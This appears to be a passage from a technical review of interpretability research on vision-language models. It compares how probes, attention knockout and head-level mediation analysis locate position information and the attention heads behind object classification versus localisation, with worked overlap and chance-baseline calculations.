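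The linear probes of Schaumlöffel and colleagues favour the second explanation. They could recover the row and column of tokens from the early layers of both vision encoders, but much less well from the final layers. After the projector, mainly the four corners of the picture were still easy to identify. Position then became decodable again inside the language model, with accuracy peaking around layer 7 in InternVL and around layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which LLaVA model has which peak.)

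Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the corner tokens let the language model infer where each row ends. The probes were more accurate for tokens at these row breaks, which fits the suggestion but does not prove it. LLaVA's grid is always 24 × 24, so the model may instead have learned the row length during training. If ablating only the corner tokens made the model's bounding boxes much less accurate, that would be better evidence that it uses them.

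Similarly, accurate decoding at layer 12 does not show that LLaVA's boxes depend on the position information there. The full shuffle is stronger evidence. If the image tokens already contained usable coordinates when they entered the language model, and the model relied on them, it could still locate the dog after the shuffle. LLaVA scored 1.9%, so it needs the tokens to be in the right places in the sequence. To link this dependence to the signal at layer 12, researchers would have to change only that signal and check whether the box moved accordingly.

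### Position information in the background

Other VLMs seem to get more of their position information from the vision encoder, and much of it is outside the object tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. In its simplest pictures, three coloured squares appear in a row or column, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". To do this, the model needs to know the order of the squares but not their coordinates.

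A linear probe was first trained on the tokens of the squares, just after the projector, to tell left, middle and right apart, and it was almost perfect on new pictures. When applied to the background, it also labelled the tokens above and below the left square as "left", and those above and below the other two squares as "middle" and "right". The order information therefore formed vertical strips in the picture.

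The researchers then tested whether the models use this order information. Suppose one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and another shows the reverse. The researchers replace the red square's tokens in the first picture with those from the second, and do the same for the blue square. Every colour stays where it was, but the red and blue tokens now come from the opposite side. If the model relies on order information inside those tokens, its answer for the square to the left of the green one should be blue.

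In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but exchanging the whole strips did, even at the language model's input. The order information this model uses therefore cannot be only in the object tokens. The experiment does not show which background tokens matter, because the two exchanges differ greatly in size. Each square covers 2 × 2 tokens, and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the 12 × 12 grid, exchanging them replaces 96 of the 144 tokens, while exchanging the squares replaces only 8.

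Perhaps the strips appear because a background token mainly carries its own row and column, and the probe labels it "left" for that reason. This would fit when the strips appear in each model. Gemma's encoder adds a position signal to every patch at the start, and the strips are present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder supplies position inside its attention layers, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers. The squares' tokens contain more than their own row and column. Cui and colleagues moved the row of squares so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another, and a probe trained on both layouts could tell the two cases apart.

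The language model can also produce order information by itself. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour in the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and replaced the background tokens with those of a blank picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. After these replacements, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers reversed the answer. They therefore describe the language model as a backup for the vision encoder.

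Pixtral-12B seems to always depend on this backup. Exchanging strips at the input to its language model had no effect, and the answer changed only when the researchers exchanged them in layers 8 to 17. Pixtral-12B was also the weakest of the five models on these pictures, with 55% accuracy on the squares.

Cui and colleagues extended the test to COCO photographs by strengthening the order information in every image token, without giving the model the correct answer. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on questions about left and right or above and below, compared with 13.1% for random changes. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used whichever strength worked best for each photograph. The effect was smaller when they chose one strength on some photographs and tested it on others. In that test, which included few examples, the method corrected 10 of 31 horizontal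 errors and 8 of 21 vertical ones, compared with 5 and 4 for random changes.

### Causal tracing in vision encoders

A different experiment also gives weak evidence that influential tokens often lie outside the object. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) degraded a picture with noise or blur, restored one token at one layer of the vision encoder, and measured how much of the original result returned. They then checked whether the tokens with the largest effects overlapped the object's bounding box. The correlation between effect and overlap was only 0.062 over 100 samples in CLIP, and about 0.05 or lower in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-2.

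The paper measures overlap as the IoU between a single patch and the whole box, which mixes the object's size with the token's location and could hide a real relationship. A patch entirely inside the dog's box, which covers 144 patches, would score 1 ÷ 144 = 0.007, while a patch inside a box of nine patches would score 0.11. One of the paper's examples of a poorly aligned token has a large effect and an IoU of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside a box of about 20 patches would score the same. Some influential tokens did have no overlap with the target. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure of how common such tokens are.

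### Reconciling the results

Localisation can depend on object tokens even if background tokens carry position, as the evidence suggests. Replacing the dog's tokens with averages removes both the information that they belong to a dog and any information about where they are. Even if the surrounding tokens still recorded position perfectly, the language model would have nothing to match to the word "dog". Ablating object tokens can therefore show that localisation needs them, but not that they contain the position. The exchange of strips is a better test of where position is stored because it preserves the colours and changes the order information.

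The results on where position comes from are harder to reconcile. LLaVA and InternVL fail to produce correct boxes when the sequence is wrong, whereas Qwen2-VL follows the order information in the tokens even when it conflicts with the sequence. This is most likely because the models differ. In LLaVA's encoder, most of the decodable position information is gone by the final layers, so its language model may have to reconstruct it, as Pixtral's apparently does. InternVL fits this pattern less well. Its performance drops sharply when object tokens change places, which would make sense if the tokens carried some position information of their own, but the probes find little of it at the end of the encoder.

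The difference may also come from the tasks, since a model could identify which of two objects is further left without locating either one's edges. A researcher could separate these explanations by swapping strips in LLaVA-1.5 and asking for a bounding box. If the box stayed on the same side of the picture, LLaVA would be using the sequence. If it moved to the other side, the background tokens would matter for boxes too.

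## Finding the layers and attention heads each task depends on

Classification and localisation both fail without the object tokens, but the language model may use different layers or attention heads to access those tokens for each task. To find the layers, Schaumlöffel and colleagues first blocked access to the object tokens a few layers at a time. They then tested every head separately.

### Blocking access to the object

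Their attention knockout stops every token after the image, in both the question and the model's answer, from attending to the object tokens in the chosen layers. (One figure caption describes the blocked tokens as image tokens, but the main text and another caption describe them as the tokens after the image.) They block all heads in four consecutive layers at a time, so the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B give eight tests. In the blocked layers, the words "bounding box coordinates of the dog" can still attend to the grass but not to the dog's 144 tokens.

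In both LLaVA models, blocking early to middle layers lowers the scores most. Blocking later layers makes little difference, presumably because the query tokens already hold the information needed for the answer. In InternVL, the largest drops come from blocking middle to later layers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues see both tasks depending on the same earlier layers in all three models, with localisation then depending on further layers that classification does not depend on. They suggest that the model identifies the object before locating it. In LLaVA, blocking lowers localisation scores most in roughly the layers where their probes could best decode the positions of image tokens.

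When the researchers blocked one layer at a time, localisation still dropped sharply in the same regions, but classification stayed largely stable. They report that wider blocks, including groups of six layers, have a stronger effect, particularly on classification. The increase may be modest, since they describe classification as largely stable in the caption for both the six-layer and single-layer tests. They attribute the stronger effect to the model gathering information about the object over several layers. If the query tokens could pick up "dog" in any of six layers, for example, classification would fail only when the block covered all six.

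This makes the evidence for two steps less clear. If only localisation fails when the block covers layers 12 to 15, those layers may do something that only localisation needs, or classification may normally use them too but still work with information from other layers. The stricter scoring of boxes could also make localisation look more fragile, even if both tasks use information about the object from exactly the same layers.

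Information about the dog can also reach the question despite the block, because later image tokens can still attend to the dog's tokens, and the question tokens can then attend to those later tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues also blocked the tokens around the object, localisation performance fell further.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, ran a similar knockout on photographs of one object beside, behind or in front of another. Blocking an equal number of random tokens, as a control, did less damage. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, localisation performance fell most when they applied the knockout in layers 16 to 19. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, localisation was most sensitive in layers 16 to 23. These results support the idea that localisation depends on a limited band of layers, but they cannot show whether naming comes first, because the study's other task was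 judging spatial relations such as "left of" and "behind".

### Patching one head at a time

Four layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B contain 128 heads, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues could not tell from the knockout which of them matter, so they used causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching. For each of 50 photographs, they used the original as the source image and a copy with the object removed by inpainting as the base image.

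The researchers run the model on the source image and record a single head's output at the prompt tokens. They then run it with the same prompt on the base image, which has no dog, and patch in the recorded output. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carried information about the dog that helps produce the answer. Repeating this for every head in LLaVA-1.5 7B takes more than 1,000 patched runs per photograph and task.

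The model does not write its own answer in these runs. The researchers feed it the correct answer one token at a time and record the probability that it gave to each token (teacher forcing). They summarise the probabilities *p* of the *n* answer tokens as the perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For a single token, perplexity is 1 ÷ *p*, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a perplexity of 8 to 0.125. Leaving out brackets and other fixed tokens greatly raises a box's perplexity. If eight digits have a perplexity of 8, adding twelve tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly would lower it to about 2.3 and hide much of the difference between runs.

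The mediation fraction (MF) is the share of the gap between the base run and the source run that patching one head closes:

MF = (*P*base − *P*patched) ÷ (*P*base − *P*src)

Suppose the correct answer has a perplexity of 8 without the dog, 2 with the dog, and 5 after patching. The MF is then (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.50. A value of 1 would mean this one head fully restores the answer, and 0 that it makes no difference. The result depends on the scale. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to log perplexity, which gives about 0.34 for the same head. The table also includes the result for plain probability, assuming a single-token answer.

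| Scale | Base | Source | Patched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Log perplexity | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| Probability | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

For a single photograph, perplexity and log perplexity put the heads in the same order, because a head that lowers one also lowers the other. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues rank heads by their mean MF over many photographs, and then the two measures can give different orders. Suppose the source perplexity is always 2, and head A lowers the perplexity from 8 to 5 in each of two photographs. Head B lowers it from 8 to 2.5 in one photograph and does nothing in the other. Head A then has the higher mean MF on perplexity (0.50 versus 0.46), but head B has the higher mean MF on log perplexity (0.42 versus 0.34).

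A photograph in which removing the object barely changes the perplexity can distort the mean much more. If the perplexity is 2.1 without the object, 2.0 with it and 2.3 after patching, the MF is (2.1 − 2.3) ÷ (2.1 − 2.0) = −2, even though the patch changed very little. One such photograph lowers the mean over 50 photographs by 0.04. These cases may be common for classification, because the analysis uses the yes/no prompt, and the models often answered "yes" to it when the object was missing. In their relation task, Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only pairs for which the model was right with the object present and did worse without it.

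### Where the influential heads are

In LLaVA, most heads with an MF clearly different from zero are in layers 11 to 16, for both tasks. In InternVL, they are in layers 16 to 22. Nearly all heads in other layers score close to zero. This agrees well with the knockout. Liu and colleagues also found the strongest effects in LLaVA-1.5 13B around layers 11 to 16, although they used different photographs and log perplexity. So the choice of scale probably doesn't explain where the influential heads are, but it could still affect which of them score highest.

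Localisation is concentrated in fewer heads than classification, whose heads are spread more widely over early and middle layers. The top heads for the two tasks only partly overlap. If many heads in different layers contribute to classification, that would help explain why blocking one layer hardly affects it. But the two experiments use different classification prompts, so their results are only loosely comparable.

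The difference in concentration may also come partly from the method, which patches heads only at the prompt tokens. The model gives its yes/no answer directly after the last prompt token, so patching can detect any head that influences the answer. But the model writes a box digit by digit, and may attend to the picture again for each digit. Patching would miss a head that locates the dog only at that stage, because the picture in the patched run has no dog. Teacher forcing may hide other heads, because the model is given the correct left and top edges before it predicts the right and bottom ones.

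Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that a handful of heads mediate nearly the entire effect. Patching heads one at a time cannot show this, because their MF values are not simply additive. If one head passes information to another in a later layer, patching either may restore the answer, so the same information is counted twice. Two heads may also both be necessary for the answer, in which case patching only one may do nothing and both score zero. Researchers could test the conclusion directly by patching the ten highest-scoring heads together and measuring how much of the gap they close.

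### Negative values and the sample of 50 photographs

Some heads have a negative MF, especially in InternVL. In the example with perplexities of 8 and 2, a patch that raised the perplexity from 8 to 9.5 would give an MF of (8 − 9.5) ÷ (8 − 2) = −0.25, because the head's output from the picture with the dog made the correct answer less likely. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that these heads carry signals that conflict with the base image or with the correct answer.

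Heads with a negative MF don't necessarily harm the model. Liu and colleagues, who also found negative values, set the outputs of those heads to zero. Accuracy declined gradually, by different amounts in different models, and did not consistently improve. A negative MF therefore seems to mean that the head's output fits badly into a run where all the other heads have processed a picture without the object, though the same head may be helpful in normal use.

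The exact ranking of heads is uncertain because the sample has only 50 photographs. With one object per photograph, it cannot include all 80 COCO classes, and it may contain few very small objects. If a head's MF has a standard deviation of 0.3 across photographs, the standard error of its mean is 0.3 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.04, so the true mean could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. A head with a mean of 0.5 would still stand out, but heads with means of 0.10 and 0.05 could well swap ranks in another sample. Because nearly all heads score close to zero, the order far down the list probably depends a lot on the choice of photographs. Ranking the heads separately on two halves of a larger sample would show how far down the ranking is reliable.

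### Choosing heads by where they look

Causal mediation needs a separate run for every head. Recording every head's attention weights during an ordinary run takes much less compute. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in ten VLMs to find what they call localization heads. They gave each model a picture and a phrase that refers to an object, and recorded the attention weights from the last text token to the image tokens.

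They selected heads by two criteria. The attention sum is the total weight that a head gives to the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a head passes if this is at least 0.24, meaning that 24% of its attention goes to the image. The second criterion, spatial entropy, measures whether that attention forms a compact cluster. The researchers mark the image tokens that receive more than the average weight, and join marked tokens that touch, including diagonally, into groups. If group *i* contains a share *q*ᵢ of the marked tokens, the spatial entropy is

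*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

A single group of 144 tokens gives *H* = 0. If the 144 tokens form two groups of 108 and 36, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and *H* is about 0.56. For each of 1,000 RefCOCO samples, Kang and colleagues picked the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that pass the first criterion. They then ranked the heads by how often each was picked.

In LLaVA-1.5 7B, two heads in layer 14 ranked highest. That layer is within the range that the mediation analysis identified, but this does not show that the same heads have a high MF. Kang and colleagues then combined the attention maps of the top three heads, kept the region with above-average attention, and drew a box around its largest part. For 86.5% of the RefCOCO validation set, this box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. Shikra-7B, a model trained to write coordinates, reaches 87.0%. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the method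 scores 87.2% when it selects heads by both spatial entropy and attention sum, 31.3% with spatial entropy alone, and 23.9% with attention sum alone.

The maps show that a few heads attend to the right place, but not that the model uses those heads when it writes a box. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B for the coordinates in text, it scored only 2.92% on RefCOCOg, a related dataset, compared with 82.3% for boxes from the attention maps. They suggest that the heads may give only "indirect support" to the written answer. The 2.92% score is surprisingly low for a model trained on RefCOCO boxes, so the prompt or how the researchers read the coordinates may be partly responsible.

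The original LLaVA-13B shows a similar contrast, though. Boxes from its attention maps are correct for 82.8% of the RefCOCO validation set, but in the test by Chen and colleagues, the model did about as well as chance at picking the quarter of the picture that held an object. The two tests use different pictures and questions, but they suggest that a model can attend to the right place and still be unable to report it.

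### Why looking at an object is not only for locating it

A head's attention to the dog doesn't show that the answer depends on the dog's position, because the model would also have to attend to the dog to report its colour or breed. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) found heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whichever part of a picture the model is describing. They showed the model six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and ranked the heads by how much they attended to the panel in question. They then forced the top 100 of the 1,152 heads to attend to one panel and asked about the strip as a whole. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Heads selected with Kang and colleagues' method also redirected the answers well above chance, though less reliably. Heads that reveal where an object is can therefore also influence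 how the model describes it.

However, the effect of redirecting a set of heads may not be specific to those heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, selected 12 sets of 100 heads in the same model and redirected each set's attention within a grid of four photographs. None of the sets steered the answer significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Their score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. Random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them can easily mislead. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the released code for *Gaze Heads* compares against only one random set.

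Kadir and Sonntag also found that the model relies on heads identified with object-finding prompts when it classifies objects. They gave the model prompts such as "Find the truck." and ranked the heads by how much the tokens of the request attended to the truck. They then blocked the top 100 heads from attending to the image and asked the model which of four classes an ImageNet photograph showed. The probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12, while blocking 250 random sets of heads from the same layers had an average effect close to zero.

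The result depended on which tokens they read the attention from. When they ranked the heads by attention from the last prompt token, as Kang and colleagues do, blocking the top heads harmed classification no more than blocking random ones. Changing only which tokens the attention was read from typically replaced about half of the top 100 heads. Kang and colleagues also select heads by different criteria, so it remains unclear whether their localization heads matter for classification.

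*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) gives another example of heads that focus on an object and help to name it. These heads mainly carry information from inside an object's box to the token just before the object's name. Setting their outputs to zero made the name harder to predict than doing the same to an equal number of random heads in each layer.

### Reading a head's output

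Researchers can also rank heads by the information in their output. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) split visual reasoning problems into 5,744 smaller questions and labelled each by which of eight functions it requires. They then trained a linear probe for each head and function. A head ranks highly for a function if the probe can use the head's output, together with the average output of its layer, to distinguish questions that require that function from the others.

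The ablation results suggest that some of these heads matter. With the top 10% of heads for "low-level visual reception" suppressed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 30.0% of such questions correctly, compared with 83.2% with random heads suppressed. For "high-level visual reception", which includes recognising objects, the figures were 73.2% and 84.6%.

These categories do not correspond exactly to localisation and classification. Low-level reception includes position along with colour, shape, size and motion, so a head could rank highly for that category without helping to locate objects. A probe could also succeed because a head's output reflects the type of question being asked, even if the head contributes no information from the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the heads that Jiang and colleagues identified served more than one function.

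Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, avoid training a probe. A language model has a vector for each word or part of a word that it can write, and they try to reconstruct a head's outputs as weighted sums of a few of these vectors:

*H* ≈ *WD*

Here *H* contains the head's outputs for many examples, *D* the word vectors, and *W* the weights. The method adds one word at a time, choosing the word that best matches the part of *H* that the current sum does not explain. To find heads for a particular topic, the researchers allow only words from a list, such as the class names in a dataset, and rank the heads by how much of the variation in their outputs those words explain.

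They tested the ranking in LLaVA-NeXT 7B on six image classification datasets. Reversing the sign of the top 32 heads' outputs severely damaged classification on all six, while reversing 32 random heads in the same layers did much less damage. The heads they found for handwritten digits also mattered for traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This suggests the method finds heads for a subject or a group of words, which several tasks may share.

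Basile and colleagues did not test bounding boxes, and their method would be hard to apply to them. Box coordinates are written in digits, so the highest-ranking heads might only help write numbers. A word list containing "left", "right", "top" and "bottom" would suit questions about position better, but the heads it picked out might have little to do with finding an object's edges.

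## Measuring how far the two sets of components overlap

Each attention head now has two mediation fractions, one for classification and one for localisation. The simplest way to compare the tasks is to list the highest-scoring heads for each and count how many appear on both lists. Among the top 10 heads for each task, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found two shared heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they found 20 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, 15 in LLaVA-1.5 13B and 18 in InternVL-3.5 8B. They conclude that the heads that matter most for the two tasks are "largely distinct".

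Whether 20 shared heads out of 50 is a small overlap depends on how many heads two unrelated lists would share by chance, and how many two lists for the same task would share. The paper gives neither number. The first is easy to estimate, but the second would take new experiments.

### Comparing the counts with chance

For two lists of *k* heads with *s* heads in common, the Jaccard overlap (shared heads divided by heads on either list) is

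*J* = *s* ÷ (2*k* − *s*)

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the Jaccard overlap is 20 ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.25. This is lower than the 40% of each list that the tasks share because the denominator counts the unshared heads of both lists. Two lists with half their heads in common would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

Now suppose someone picks two lists of *k* heads at random from a model with *N* heads. Each head on one list has a probability of *k* ÷ *N* of being on the other, so the average number in common is

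*k* × (*k* ÷ *N*) = *k*² ÷ *N*

LLaVA-1.5 7B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers of 32, so two random lists of 50 would share 2.4 heads on average (50 × 50 ÷ 1,024). The real lists share about eight times as many. The paper does not give the totals for the other two models, but their language models are Vicuna 13B, which normally has 40 layers of 40 heads, and Qwen3-8B, which normally has 36 layers of 32. The last column of the table repeats the calculation using only the layers that contain most of the influential heads.

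| Model | Heads | In both top 50s | Jaccard overlap | Chance, all layers | Chance, main layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 13.0 (192 heads) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1,600 | 15 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 10.4 (240 heads) |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 1,152 | 18 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 11.2 (224 heads) |

Each overlap is eight to ten times what would be expected by chance if heads were drawn from the whole model. The top 10 lists provide less evidence because they are so short. In InternVL, two random lists of 10 would share at least one head about 8% of the time, so the single shared head is weak evidence. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, two random lists would share two or more heads only about 0.4% of the time.

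But a random draw from the whole model is too weak a baseline. The influential heads for both tasks are concentrated in a few layers, so the two lists were likely to come from the same part of the network. If both lists for LLaVA-1.5 7B came entirely from layers 11 to 16, which contain 192 heads, chance alone would give about 13 shared heads (2,500 ÷ 192), and a count of 20 or more would occur roughly 1% of the time. Under the same assumption for LLaVA-1.5 13B, a count of 15 or more would occur roughly 6% of the time, which is unremarkable.

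The figures for the main layers are only an illustration, because some of the top 50 heads, particularly for classification, are outside these layers. If all 50 localisation heads but only 35 of the 50 classification heads were in layers 11 to 16, the expected overlap by chance would be 50 × 35 ÷ 192 = 9.1 heads. The right baseline for LLaVA-1.5 7B is therefore probably between 2.4 and 13.

A researcher with the full rankings could calculate the overlap expected by chance properly by fixing the number of heads each task has in each layer and randomising which heads those are. In a layer of 32 heads with 12 localisation heads and 9 classification heads, chance gives 12 × 9 ÷ 32 = about 3.4 shared heads, and adding up the layers gives the baseline for the model. This would separate using the same layers from using the same heads within them, which the raw count combines.

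A third task would provide an even more informative baseline, because any question about the dog requires heads that carry information from its image tokens to the question. If localisation also shared 20 of its top 50 heads with "What colour is the dog?", sharing 20 with classification would be little evidence of a special relationship between locating and naming. If it shared only 10 with the colour question, the link between localisation and classification would look closer than "largely distinct" suggests.

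### What "largely distinct" can mean

The counts support a modest version of the claim. In all three models, 30 to 35 of the top 50 heads for one task are missing from the top 50 for the other, and the top 10 lists overlap even less. A list of classification heads would therefore be a poor guide to the heads that matter most for bounding boxes.

The overlap is well above what a random draw of heads from the model would give, so the counts do not show that the tasks use unrelated sets of heads. An unshared head may also serve both tasks. A head that ranks 50th for localisation and 51st for classification counts as unshared, even though it matters about equally for both. Such cases could be common near the end of a list of 50, where the scores are probably small and close together.

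The overlap also depends on how many heads each list includes. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the shared portion rises from 20% of the top 10 heads to 40% of the top 50, and it would reach 100% if the lists included every head. The rise could mean that the strongest heads are the most specialised, while weaker heads contribute to many tasks. But with lists of 10, one more shared head would change the portion by ten percentage points. Plotting the overlap for every list length, alongside the overlap expected by chance, would show whether there is a real trend.

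Comparing the scores themselves would also help. Suppose one head has a mediation fraction of 0.40 for localisation and 0.05 for classification, and another has 0.12 and 0.11. Both may be on both lists and count equally as shared, although localisation depends on the first head much more than classification does. A scatter plot of each head's two scores would show how many heads matter much more for one task and how many matter similarly for both.

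### How well one task agrees with itself

Noise in the rankings would keep even two identical mechanisms from producing identical lists, so the overlap between two localisation lists made from different photographs is a practical ceiling for the overlap between localisation and classification. With lists of 50 heads, 20 shared between localisation and classification would be a lot if the two localisation lists shared only 25, but much weaker evidence of a common mechanism if they shared 48.

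The two tasks may have different amounts of noise. Say that the two lists for localisation share 30 heads and two lists for classification share 40. If the noise in each list is independent, and few of the shared heads are there by chance, two tasks that really used the same heads would share about

√(30 × 40) ≈ 35

The observed 20 would then be 57% of what was attainable, and not the 40% that the raw count suggests.

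To measure the ceiling, a researcher should make each list from different photographs, preferably two new sets of 50. Splitting the original sample in half would make the ceiling too low for the published counts, because lists from 25 photographs will be noisier than lists from 50. The comparison between tasks should also use different photographs for each task. If both tasks use the same 50, an odd photograph that raises a head's score for both could put that head on both lists.

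Photographs are only one source of variation. Rewording the localisation prompt might change the heads noticeably. A random seed also matters wherever the procedure involves chance, such as in the choice of photographs or in the inpainting, if a diffusion model does it. (Training the model again from another seed would not help here. Heads in separately trained models have no fixed correspondence, so head 5 in one model may do the job of head 19 in the other.)

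Work on text-only models suggests that the ceiling can be well below complete agreement. Yang and colleagues found 73% agreement between two styles of prompt. If that rate applied to lists of 50 heads, the ceiling would be about 36 shared heads, and 20 shared heads would be a little over half the ceiling. Their heads and methods were quite different, so this is only a rough guide to what a VLM would show.

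The method for finding the components may matter even more than the prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to approximate the effect of patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when both came from EAP-IG. An overlap of 0.25 between classification and localisation is therefore similar to the overlap between two methods applied to one task. Schaumlöffel and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by using one method for both tasks, but another method might select quite different heads and change the count.

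### Heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons

Researchers can divide a language model into attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with one such block per layer. They can also divide each block into thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the token's representation. Two tasks may use all the same blocks but few of the same neurons, so whether they appear to share a mechanism can depend on which units researchers compare.

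Li and Subramani tested this in five text-only models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying a person from a sentence with two names, finding the colour of an object in a passage, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

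The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Under EAP-IG, every pair of tasks in the two Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard overlap between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying a person were sometimes identical. When the units were neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in all five models, except between the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark and had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

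Chance explains much of the high overlap in Gemma. Gemma's smaller circuits consist almost entirely of feed-forward blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. If two circuits each contained 22 of the 26 blocks, chosen at random, they would share 22² ÷ 26 = 18.6 blocks on average, for a Jaccard overlap of 18.6 ÷ (44 − 18.6) = 0.73. So an overlap of 0.25 between sets drawn from 192 heads can be stronger evidence of task-related sharing than an overlap of 0.7 between sets drawn from 26 blocks.

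Overlap was much lower in some of the other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shared an average of 26 components with the circuit for another task, while 31 were only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other, giving a Jaccard overlap of about 26 ÷ 89 = 0.29. Only 17 of the model's 700 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little for a given token.

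The mediation analysis of LLaVA and InternVL covers attention heads but not feed-forward blocks. If blocks are as widely shared in VLMs as in these text models, including them would probably raise the overlap between classification and localisation. Counting individual neurons instead of whole blocks might lower it again. Neither result would contradict the counts for heads, because two tasks can share large components but use different parts within them.

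But neurons have a drawback as a unit of comparison. On average, the components in a task's circuit made up most of the circuit for any single example (the median across models and tasks was 88.6%), whereas for neurons the median was only 3.9%. The few neurons that recur across examples may be specific to a task, but most of the neurons the model relies on for one addition problem are not among those it regularly uses for addition. A low overlap between two neuron circuits is therefore based on only a small part of what the model does on each task.

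### Different components that do the same job

Counting shared components also cannot show whether the unshared ones do different things. Nikankin and colleagues tested this directly for pictures and text, using five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, finding an object by its position, recalling a fact and judging sentiment. Across these tasks and three VLMs, the circuits for the visual and textual versions of a task shared an average of only 18% of their components.

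Their components are more specific than the heads in the mediation analysis, because the same head at two tokens counts as two components. They also include neurons, so the 18% is not directly comparable to 20 heads out of 50. The circuits also differ in size. The average textual circuit contains 7% of all components, and the average visual one contains 15%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their Jaccard overlap would be only 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47. Much of the size difference probably comes from the image tokens, which outnumber the text tokens that describe the same content.

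Nikankin and colleagues correct for chance with random circuits of the same sizes. If *R* is the overlap of those circuits, the normalised overlap is

(*J* − *R*) ÷ (1 − *R*)

Two random lists of 50 heads, drawn from all the heads in LLaVA-1.5 7B, have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.025. With this formula, the overlap of 0.25 between classification and localisation becomes (0.25 − 0.025) ÷ 0.975 = 0.23. If the random lists are drawn only from layers 11 to 16, *R* is about 0.15 and the corrected overlap is 0.12. The correction therefore depends on the same decision about which heads could have been on the lists.

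They then swapped parts of the circuits between the two tasks. They divided each circuit into the components at the data (the picture or its textual equivalent), those at the question and those at the last token. To test the question part, they replaced the visual circuit's components at the question with those from the textual circuit. They ran the visual task with this hybrid circuit, replacing the activations of all components outside it with values from a different prompt. They did the reverse for the textual task.

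The researchers judged the hybrid circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit preserves. Suppose the full model scores the correct answer 5 units higher than a wrong one. With every component's activation replaced, it scores the correct answer 3 units lower, and with only the hybrid circuit intact, it scores it 4 units higher. The faithfulness is then (4 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3) ≈ 0.88. To interpret this result, the researchers compared it with the faithfulness of the original circuit and of a circuit in which random components replaced the same part.

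Swapping the components at the question or at the last token made little difference to faithfulness, even though the two sets had few components in common. So nearly separate sets of heads and neurons can be interchangeable for answering a question. The researchers see this as a form of redundancy, with different components implementing similar functions. Swapping the data components, however, left the circuit doing no better than it did with random components in their place.

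This weakens the case for inferring different mechanisms from different heads, but it does not show that classification and localisation heads are interchangeable. Nikankin and colleagues varied the data while keeping the question fixed, but comparing classification with localisation means asking different questions about the same picture. The image tokens have the same values for both tasks, so any difference between the mechanisms should arise at the question tokens and the last token, where the visual and textual circuits were interchangeable.

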